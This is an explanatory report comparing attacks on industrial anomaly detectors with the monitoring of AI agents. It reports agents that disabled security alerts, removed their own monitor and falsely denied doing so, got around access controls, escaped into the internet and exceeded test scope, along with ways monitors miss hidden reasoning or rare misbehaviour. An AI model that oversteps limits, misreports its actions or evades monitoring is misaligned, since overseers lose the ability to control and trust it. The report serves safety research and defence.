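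Their countermeasure is a supervised classifier that uses the recent history of the process as well as its current state. It receives the current commands, level reading, forecast and residual. It also receives running totals, over the last two minutes, of the commands, the changes in the reading and forecast, and the size of the residuals. A level reading can be plausible at every second and still fit badly with two minutes of pump and valve commands. They chose two minutes so that the alarm would come before the overflow.

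A random forest using this data had precision and recall above 99%. A support vector machine using the same data had a recall of only 15%, so the history alone wasn't enough for high recall.

The 99% result is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a new attack. The training data contained labelled examples of the same attack, and Ghaeini and colleagues shuffled the records before splitting them into training and test sets. The attacker also kept the false residuals at 70% of their natural size, which the forest may have learned to recognise. Adding random noise to the false readings raised the share of missed attack records from 0.4% to as much as 4.5%, but this test did not include an attacker who redesigns the attack.

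| Defence | Result under attack | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Recall below 58% | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Recall of 6–69% | Yes |
| Padding with zeros | 93–95% caught | Not fully |
| Padding with made-up readings | 92–96% caught | No |
| Test for missing noise | 89–99% caught | No |
| Loop test | F1 of 0.44–1.00 | No |
| Process history, random forest | Recall above 99% | No |

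The two defences tested against a fully adaptive attacker have the worst results. The others might do better under the same test, since some use information the attacker may lack, but for now their scores are best treated as upper limits.

### Adding independent evidence

An authenticated sensor signs each reading with a secret key, so the receiver can tell whether anyone has changed it in transit. Signing would block many of the attacks that alter data between a plant's controllers and its detector. It wouldn't help if the intruder controlled the device that signs the readings or physically interfered with the sensor. It's also hard to add to an old plant. Ghaeini and colleagues note that existing systems often can't use modern cryptography because of their age and performance limits.

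A grid operator doesn't have to protect every meter. In the junction example from the section on power grids, the two outgoing flows are the unknowns. If the operator protects both outgoing meters, a false incoming reading will contradict their total. With only one of them protected, an attacker can raise the other two readings by the same amount, and the incoming reading will still equal the outgoing total. Complete protection therefore requires at least as many secure meters as there are unknowns. The 118-bus grid in Li, Yang and colleagues' experiments has 117 unknown angles, so its operator would have to secure at least 117 of the 186 meters. Securing fewer would still reduce the attacker's options.

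Adding meters called phasor measurement units also makes false data harder to construct. They measure voltage angles directly, synchronise their readings by GPS, and report 10 to 60 times a second, compared with once every 2 to 4 seconds for ordinary SCADA data. But according to Li, Yang and colleagues, the protocol that carries these readings lacks the necessary security, and an attacker who can alter them too can make them match the false data.

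Where the detector gets its data may matter as much as which sensors it uses. In water systems, evasion worked best when the attacker could send the detector different data from what the PLC received. Ghaeini and colleagues recorded traffic both next to the sensors and at the SCADA level. Comparing two such records would expose an intruder who altered the data in between. They didn't test this comparison, but it targets the weakness that most of the successful attacks exploited.

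A second detector adds less if it reads the same data as the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if both rely on the same falsified sensor, they may miss the same 10%. Pairs that treat time differently fall between these two cases. Using such a pair made poisoning much harder in Kravchik and colleagues' tests, but it didn't help Hoque and colleagues catch the slowest attacks on their larger grid.

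CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against evidence from outside the control network, such as separate vibration, temperature or voltage sensors and what people can see and hear. An intruder on the network can't falsify the water level that a worker reads from a gauge on the tank. But manual checks can be too slow, because a worker who visits once a day won't catch an overflow that takes ten minutes.

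### Limiting the harm when detection fails

A hardwired safety device acts directly on the equipment. A float switch near the top of a tank, for example, can cut power to the inlet pump when the water reaches it. The switch doesn't use network data, so false readings don't affect it. Limits written into a PLC's program are weaker, because an intruder who controls the PLC can remove them, as the group in the FBI's 2026 advisory did.

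Limits on what a controller may do work in a similar way. If the water in the tank from the first section is 1 metre below the rim and rises at its normal 2 mm a second, the tank will overflow after about eight minutes. If an attacker also stops the outflow, the level will rise by 5 mm a second and reach the rim in 200 seconds. A separate timer that stops the inlet pump after three minutes, and doesn't let it restart until someone has checked the level, would keep the rise to 0.9 metres whatever the sensors reported. The designer has to plan for the worst case the attacker can create and make sure the attacker can't tamper with the timer.

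These measures cover only the dangers that their designers foresaw, and a slightly wrong chemical dose might never reach a limit. They can also help the attacker. In Kravchik and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, the attacker wanted to force a shutdown, which a safety system that stops the process would cause.

Manual operation is the last resort, and some American utilities used it after the attacks of July 2026. It needs people who still know how to run the plant. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and that operators may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. Successful evasion creates the second risk. An operator who treats the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong may be worse off than one with no detector.

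### What official guidance says about safety decisions

NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems in general, including evasion and poisoning, and ways to mitigate them. In its summary, NIST warns that these technologies "remain vulnerable to attacks" and that the consequences are worse in high-stakes domains. The warning is general and does not set a rule for safety decisions in a plant.

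The guidance from CISA and its partners warns more directly that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It states that humans remain responsible for safety. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Both documents are voluntary.

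CISA and its partners still see a role for learned detectors. They advise operators to find out how often a detector misses attacks and how many false alarms it raises for each real one. They also recommend regular red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. If the testers know how the detector works, red teaming would give a plant the adaptive test that most published defences lack.

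One piece of their advice fits poorly with the evidence on evasion. They write that as a plant's processes mature, "software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection" of more sophisticated faults. A setpoint is a fixed limit, such as a maximum pressure. A learned detector may notice faults that no fixed limit would catch, so there is good reason to add one. But if a plant replaced its fixed limits with a detector, an attacker who fooled the detector would also get past the safety threshold.

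## How are AI agents monitored, and what has monitoring caught or missed?

AI companies mostly use other AI models to monitor their agents, and these monitors usually review an action after the agent has taken it. In 2026 the companies found some misbehaviour within days and some only months later. In several of the late cases, the delay seems to have occurred because no monitor was reviewing the activity. Nobody can calculate the monitors' recall from the public record, because it contains only the cases that somebody found.

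### What a monitor can read

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, describes AI agents as programs that carry out tasks without human involvement. A typical agent consists of a language model and software that carries out the model's requests, known as tool calls, to run commands, open web pages or edit files. The software returns the result of each call, and the model then writes its next request. The full record of a task is called a transcript or trajectory.

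Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a program that keeps failing a test, and the agent deletes the test. A monitor could learn about this from four kinds of data:

- *Actions* are the changes the agent makes, in this case the missing test. Other computers often log an agent's actions too, so outsiders may notice something that the agent's developer has missed.
- *Tool calls* include the command that deleted the test and everything the agent tried before that.
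- *Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is text that the model produces before it acts. It might reveal whether the agent judged the test to be out of date or simply wanted the failure to go away.
- *Internal activations* are the numbers that the model's network computes as it processes text. A small classifier can learn patterns in them that tend to accompany deception, for example, but it's hard to be sure what a pattern means. Reading them also requires access to the running model.

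OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions. The reasoning can reveal why an agent did something, but it may be getting less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed a substantial decline in how much its reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

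This makes one of OpenAI's more encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depended partly on reasoning that now reveals less, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. In Astra's safety documentation, OpenAI also acknowledges limits caused by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

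### Why an agent might misbehave

An agent might email a customer list to an unknown address for several reasons. An outsider may have misled it by hiding an instruction in a web page it read. Its user may have asked it to "share the results", which it took as permission to send the list. Or it may have been pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

The email looks the same in every case, but the evidence of its cause is in a different place each time. A hidden instruction is in the text the agent read. To detect that the agent overstepped, the monitor has to compare the action with what the user asked for. If the agent was pursuing its own aim, the evidence might appear only in its reasoning or activations, and possibly not in a form anyone can recognise.

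Most of the published cases described here look like overstepping, in which an agent breaks rules or uses other people's systems to finish a task it was given. Overstepping can do as much harm as deliberate concealment, but it should be easier to monitor because the agent often writes down what it is doing and why. Catching these cases is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch an agent that deliberately hides its aims.

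### Who does the watching

OpenAI began by monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can read the documentation and code for their own safeguards, as AI News noted, and could in theory influence how OpenAI trains later models. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, at its highest reasoning setting. By March 2026 it had been running for five months and had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, and it covered more than 99.9% of internal agent traffic.

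About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, which people then had to review. None triggered the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so the rate of real problems that the monitor detected was even lower.

The 99.9% figure also covered only traffic from agents that staff were using for their work. It did not include model training or testing, where several of the incidents that OpenAI later disclosed took place. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluation traffic and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores.

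In July 2026, OpenAI described a newer monitor that reviews an agent's whole trajectory as it develops. If an agent looked up a password, copied a file and opened a connection, each for a plausible reason, a monitor that judged each step separately might not flag any of them. OpenAI had also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so a late action might break a rule that the user had set hours earlier.

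The monitor for outside developers covers only some of their requests:

| How the developer's software sends requests | Does the monitor review them? | Can it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer interface, in a form that lets OpenAI follow the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Newer interface, without that | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Older chat interface | No | No |

OpenAI says that other safety checks still apply to the older interface.

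When the monitor stops an agent, the developer's software receives an error. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the task automatically, to keep the records, and to have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The monitor runs asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for its result. By the time the monitor finds a problem, the agent may already have deleted data or sent a message, and stopping it won't undo that. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

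An alert to the developer may name a category of concern, but it contains no transcript and sometimes gives no reason. OpenAI stresses that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The developer has to determine whether it did, much as a plant operator has to diagnose an alarm.

Anthropic similarly combines later review with immediate blocking. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes automated monitors that read transcripts afterwards, including transcripts from training and evaluations. It also describes measures that can prevent an action, such as sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block requests.

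Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment "likely to be mitigated" by these measures if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be if it is unknown and pervasive. It also thinks that severe misalignment of the unknown, pervasive kind is very unlikely to exist.

Anthropic has had gaps in coverage too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists among the company's disclosures a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons failed to run on some traffic for eleven months. Those classifiers don't monitor agents for misbehavior, but the case shows that a safeguard can fail for months before anyone notices.

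### What the companies found, and when

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest cases all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

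In one case, an unreleased model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. The site refused its first request, and the model got around the access controls. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI used another model to grade the task, but the grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect, so it didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem.

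The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that a scoring program that misses cheating during training also rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). He thinks this may have contributed to the best-known incident of the year, in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026).

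In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the escaped agents had reached other websites, some of which people outside OpenAI had traced from public logs. At Vanderbilt University, agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times, and a public log contained their queries and one user's access key. OpenAI had acknowledged other targets but had published details only about Hugging Face.

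A separate group of researchers documented OpenAI agents on a German-language coding wiki, where they have reportedly made more than 15,000 edits since mid-May. The Next Web reported that the agents shared ways around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their content. It also noted that OpenAI's new safety monitoring, which adds 20% to its computing needs, hadn't revealed the edits. That may be slightly unfair, since the edits probably began before OpenAI introduced the monitoring.

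OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published. The company explains in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it did not disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". So in at least this case, the time between the incident and its publication overstates how long detection took.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases, also discovered late, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

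Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. It's fairly good evidence about incidents of this kind, but the first stage would have discarded any misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access.

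An outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, found another set of incidents much sooner. It gave models a hacking exercise with deliberate internet access and told them which systems were out of scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The test began on 25 July, and on 3 August the institute told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also gone beyond the scope.

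| Case | When it happened | When somebody found it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude model enters a real system during a test | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
| OpenAI agents edit a German wiki | From mid-May | Probably August | Unclear, but outside researchers made it public |
| OpenAI model pays with someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | OpenAI |
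| Models exceed the scope of a British test | From 25 July | By 3 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI agent turns off security alerts | 3 October | By 20 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent removes its monitor | By 6 October | 6 October | OpenAI |

The delays seem to shrink over the year. Broader monitoring could explain this, but so could the fact that recent cases appear in the table only if somebody found them quickly. If an agent did something in October that will take seven months to discover, nobody will add it until May 2027.

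### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

The two October cases are important beyond their immediate effects because the agents interfered with the system meant to monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both, based on a report that OpenAI updated on 20 October.

In the first case, a user told an agent not to send messages while it searched the history of a workplace chat program. Later, while repairing a testing system, the agent treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the code would match an example it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

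OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were trying too hard to follow routine instructions. That explanation fits the first case reasonably well, because the agent stretched a real instruction too far. It fits the false denial less well, though the agent could plausibly have lost track of what it had done during a long task. But in both cases the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, so they hadn't overlooked them. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet and is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

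Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't rate the two cases among its most severe. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring turned off. If an agent can edit the code that connects it to its monitor, the monitoring depends partly on the agent's cooperation, whatever its reasons for making the edit.

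### How the companies responded

OpenAI says it has strengthened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and improved its grading. It is also trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable. Mowshowitz quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and "these new monitoring systems". OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold.

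Anthropic first told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later withdrew that explanation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By the end of August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

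The second explanation seems closer to the truth. A configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 overstepped in the British test, where the testers had provided internet access on purpose.

Both companies chose what to publish. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover incidents like OpenAI's, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. The wiki case supports this view, since OpenAI discussed it only after outsiders had.

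### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They concluded this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made the models safe.

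They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. For example, suppose an assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only about 84% sure after the assessment returns "low".

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, a researcher from METR (2026) testing Anthropic's monitors got past them with modest effort, although METR thought current models would find this very hard.

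The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the company's feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusions.

Anthropic had already conceded some of the same points in its report, warning that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities might change suddenly as they get larger. The two sides therefore agree on the rating and several of its weaknesses, and disagree mainly about how much confidence the evidence supports.

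If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, the rating will become less reliable as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for this review. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

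## Which lessons from plants carry over to AI agents?

The lessons about evidence carry over best. A monitor can only use what its data contains, and its score on ordinary misbehaviour is a poor guide to how well it would detect an agent that hides what it is doing. The comparison is weaker where plant detectors rely on physics, because no physical law limits what an agent can write. Another difference is that AI companies can test their agents in ways that no utility could test an intruder.

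### The argument by analogy

The argument from plants to agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned detectors often fail against someone who shapes the data they read.
2. An AI agent shapes much of the data its monitor reads.
3. Therefore, a monitor's good scores on ordinary misbehaviour do not show that it would catch an agent that hides.

In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument using malware instead of plants. For decades, malicious programs have checked whether they are running in an analyst's test environment and behaved harmlessly if so. An agent with tools might also notice signs of a test and respond to them. "We do not claim that agents are malware," they write, and their argument doesn't require an agent to have a stable goal, because training alone could produce different behaviour in tests and in real use. They don't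 discuss power or water plants, so the comparison with plants is an inference from two separate bodies of research.

The water experiments showed that whether learned detectors fail depends on the attacker's access. There is also some direct evidence about AI. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that models trained against a monitor, or only on documents describing one, can learn to misbehave without revealing it in their written reasoning.

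How much an agent shapes its monitor's data depends on what the monitor reads. An agent writes its own reasoning, but not the user's messages or the records that other computers keep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews many of a coding agent's actions before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

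A monitor that reads an agent's actions should be harder to evade than one that reads only its explanations, because the agent usually can't change a tool call without changing its effect. This resembles the water experiments in which the same false readings had to both mislead the controller and get past the detector.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only that a kind of evidence is missing. It doesn't imply that a monitor would fail, or that any current agent is hiding something.

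### How agents differ from plants

A false tank level has to be consistent with the flows in and out, or a flow meter the attacker hasn't tampered with may expose it. An agent's written reasoning has no such physical constraint, and a false explanation can be as plausible as a true one. The closest equivalent is a limit on computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that bounds how much step-by-step computation a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do without writing anything down. On a hard enough problem, the model therefore has to write out some of its working.

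But this limit may protect monitors less as models improve. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI reported that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that even when a model needed written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning could fail to reveal what had influenced its answer. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, so they show that information can go missing without any attempt to hide it.

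Companies can pause an AI agent, copy it and run the same task again, while a utility can't make an intruder repeat an attack. Aonzo and colleagues recommend running each task in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. Repeated runs also help establish an agent's normal behaviour. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran 77 tasks three times each with three models and recorded which commands, files and outside computers the agents used. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than the runs in a set that included a different task. Repeated runs are less informative if an agent recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

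Many of an agent's lapses also involve no intent to hide. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user would approve. When it introduced the classifier, Anthropic said it didn't see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. In one incident it logged, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. Results about deliberate evasion help little in such cases, because catching the mistake mainly requires working out what the user wanted.

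On the other hand, an agent may know more about its monitor than an intruder knows about a plant. Erba and colleagues doubted that intruders could get recordings of earlier attacks or an accurate model of the process, but OpenAI's internal coding agents could read the documentation and code for their own safeguards. Some models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that this ability was substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in two earlier OpenAI models and slightly higher in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Claude model. Google found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for reasoning length. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily do so to mislead anyone.

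Finally, it can be hard to tell whether an agent's monitor has failed. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on testing monitors, distinguishes monitors that look for a concrete harm from those that look for bad intent. Testers can check whether a harm occurred, just as they can check whether a tank overflowed. But if an agent writes code with a security hole, the code alone may not reveal whether this was sabotage or a mistake, so testers have no reliable answer to score the monitor against. The adversarial tests used on plant detectors therefore suit monitors that look for harm better than those that look for intent.

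### A monitor cannot catch what its data does not contain

A monitor can't detect what its data leaves out, and this lesson carries over almost unchanged from plants to AI agents. Hoque and colleagues' grid detector couldn't recover a false value from message headers that didn't contain it, and an agent's log can have similar gaps. If an agent runs a script that reads private files and uploads them, the log may contain a single command and no mention of the files. As Bühler and colleagues put it, the log is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates.

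The AgentSpy system keeps a separate record of an agent's network traffic and of every request its programs make to the operating system. To test it, researchers planted malicious instructions in the reference material that agents consult. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy's fixed rules flagged 14 of those 18 and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour.

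All four misses involved the same kind of attack, which made a change inside the agent's permitted folder that would have done harm only later. The separate record revealed much more than the agent's log, but the rules covered only certain boundaries.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* found a similar gap in Anthropic's classifier. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't review file edits. Anthropic had let edits inside a project skip review because developers can inspect them later. That is a reasonable way to save time, but a better classifier wouldn't help with edits it doesn't review.

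Written reasoning can lose its value in more ways than a sensor reading can. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring it successfully:

- The model has to write its reasoning down and need it for complex tasks.
- People have to be able to read it.
- It has to match the computation that the model actually performed.
- The monitor has to notice harmful behaviour in it.
- Reading it has to reveal more than watching the agent's actions would.

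A tank-level signal depends on similar conditions, but engineers can check it against the tank. They have no equally direct way to check whether a model's stated reasoning matches its computation. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of different tests, because no single test detects every kind of mismatch.

### Good scores do not predict robustness

In Ozbek and colleagues' experiment on contaminated training data, the five plant detectors that scored best with clean data had the largest drops in score. AI monitors also have trouble when conditions change, even if nobody is trying to evade them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, but left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data. They set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary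 safe conversations.

| Misbehaviour in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% |
| Harmful answers to prompts that get around safety training | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Concealing the use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

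The monitor caught an average of 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. (The paper's average of 38.8% includes the familiar kind.) On the last two rows, it did no better than flagging conversations at random. Similarly, Kus and colleagues found that classifiers for the gas pipeline missed most attacks of a kind absent from their training data.

Feng and colleagues deliberately kept the training data narrow, whereas companies train their monitors on far more kinds of misbehaviour. But more variety had limited benefits in their tests. When the researchers trained monitors on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh, the combined training clearly helped with scheming and the concealed use of tools. For most of the other kinds, it worked little better than a set of monitors each trained on one additional kind.

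Anthropic's results for its own classifier complicate the lesson. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

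The classifier missed a smaller share of the deliberate attacks than of the ordinary lapses, the opposite of what the plant results would suggest. The tests used different data and probably different versions of the classifier, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The ordinary lapses were also hard to judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A good score on deliberate attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on ordinary lapses either.

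Apollo tested the classifier partly on attacks it never shared with Anthropic. The stronger version caught about half of those that the earlier version had missed, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen. But Apollo ran the same attacks on both versions, so the result doesn't show how well the stronger one would catch attacks redesigned to beat it. Few of the plant defences were tested against redesigned attacks either.

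### Why alarm counts barely show a loss of recall

Plant operators rarely know how many attacks their detector has missed, and AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. Then the agents start to evade the monitor, and it catches only 20% of the harmful actions.

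| Per day | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 |
| True alarms | 90 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| All alarms | about 1,090 | about 1,020 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 2.0% |

The number of missed harmful actions rises from 10 to 80, but the total number of alarms falls by only about 6%, as it would on a day when the agents took 6% fewer actions. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) identified the underlying problem, that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness when attacks are rare.

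*Misalignment classifiers* describes setting a monitor's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of traffic, such as 0.1%. Developers who keep adjusting the threshold this way will get about 1,000 alarms a day even if the monitor's recall falls.

If the company checked every alarm by hand, it would find that true alarms had fallen from 90 to 20 a day. But it would see the same fall if its agents had improved, because a detector with 90% recall would also raise about 20 true alarms a day if there were only 22 harmful actions. The drop in flags for GPT-6 Astra is ambiguous in the same way.

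Reviewing a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm wouldn't help much. With 80 missed actions among the almost one million that raised no alarm, a reviewer who checked 10,000 at random would find fewer than one missed action on average, and none about 45% of the time.

Testers can measure recall directly by planting known dangerous actions. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. (Approving the command had no effect.) The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is a bad sign for a company that relies on staff to sort through a thousand alarms a day.

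Planted actions are a good way to detect that a monitor has stopped working. They can't show that agents have started to hide, because the monitor may still catch all the undisguised planted actions. Industrial plants face the same limit when they test a retrained detector on trusted records. To measure the loss in detection in this example, testers would have to adapt the planted actions as the agents adapted their own.

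### Retraining can change both the monitor and the agent

In a plant, retraining is risky because the detector may learn an attacker's data as normal. An AI monitor that learns from past transcripts could make the same mistake if reviewers labelled a harmful transcript harmless. Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few examples can change what a monitor treats as normal. They combined their monitor with a detector that flags conversations unlike those in its training data. The combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that they had translated into Swahili. After they added 20 such conversations to the detector's training data, the share flagged fell to 7.6%, while recall on real misbehaviour stayed the same.

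This removes false alarms with little effort, but it also means that very few examples can change what the monitor accepts. Feng and colleagues didn't test what happens when some of those examples are harmful, so the risk of poisoning here is an inference from the plant research.

AI companies also face a problem that plants don't, because training can change the agent as well as the monitor. If an agent's reward depends on how its reasoning looks, training may favour reasoning that looks harmless without making the agent behave better. This can happen by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes of lost monitorability, including a leak of the agent's reasoning into the process that grades its answers, and adds another: a reward that doesn't match what the developers want.

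Reasoning can also become less informative when nobody rewards or penalises it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained small models on programming, mathematics and formal proofs. In mathematics and formal proofs, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the reward depended only on the task. Training the reasoning to satisfy a monitor made the problem worse. But adding a reward for a closer connection between the reasoning and the final output kept the monitor accurate on all three tasks.

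A utility can protect its detector by controlling the detector's training data. This lesson therefore carries over to AI companies, but they also have to control what the agent learns from being monitored. They have an advantage because they train both the detector and the agent, and can compare the agent before and after training.

### Alarm feedback is information

Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark showed that seeing whether a detector raises an alarm can be extremely useful to an attacker. A plant can hide its alarms from an intruder, but hiding is harder for a monitor that blocks an agent's actions, because the agent will notice that the action failed.

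Anthropic's classifier goes further and gives the agent the reason for each denial. The agent is also told to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. In plant terms, this is limited oracle access, though Anthropic doesn't describe it that way.

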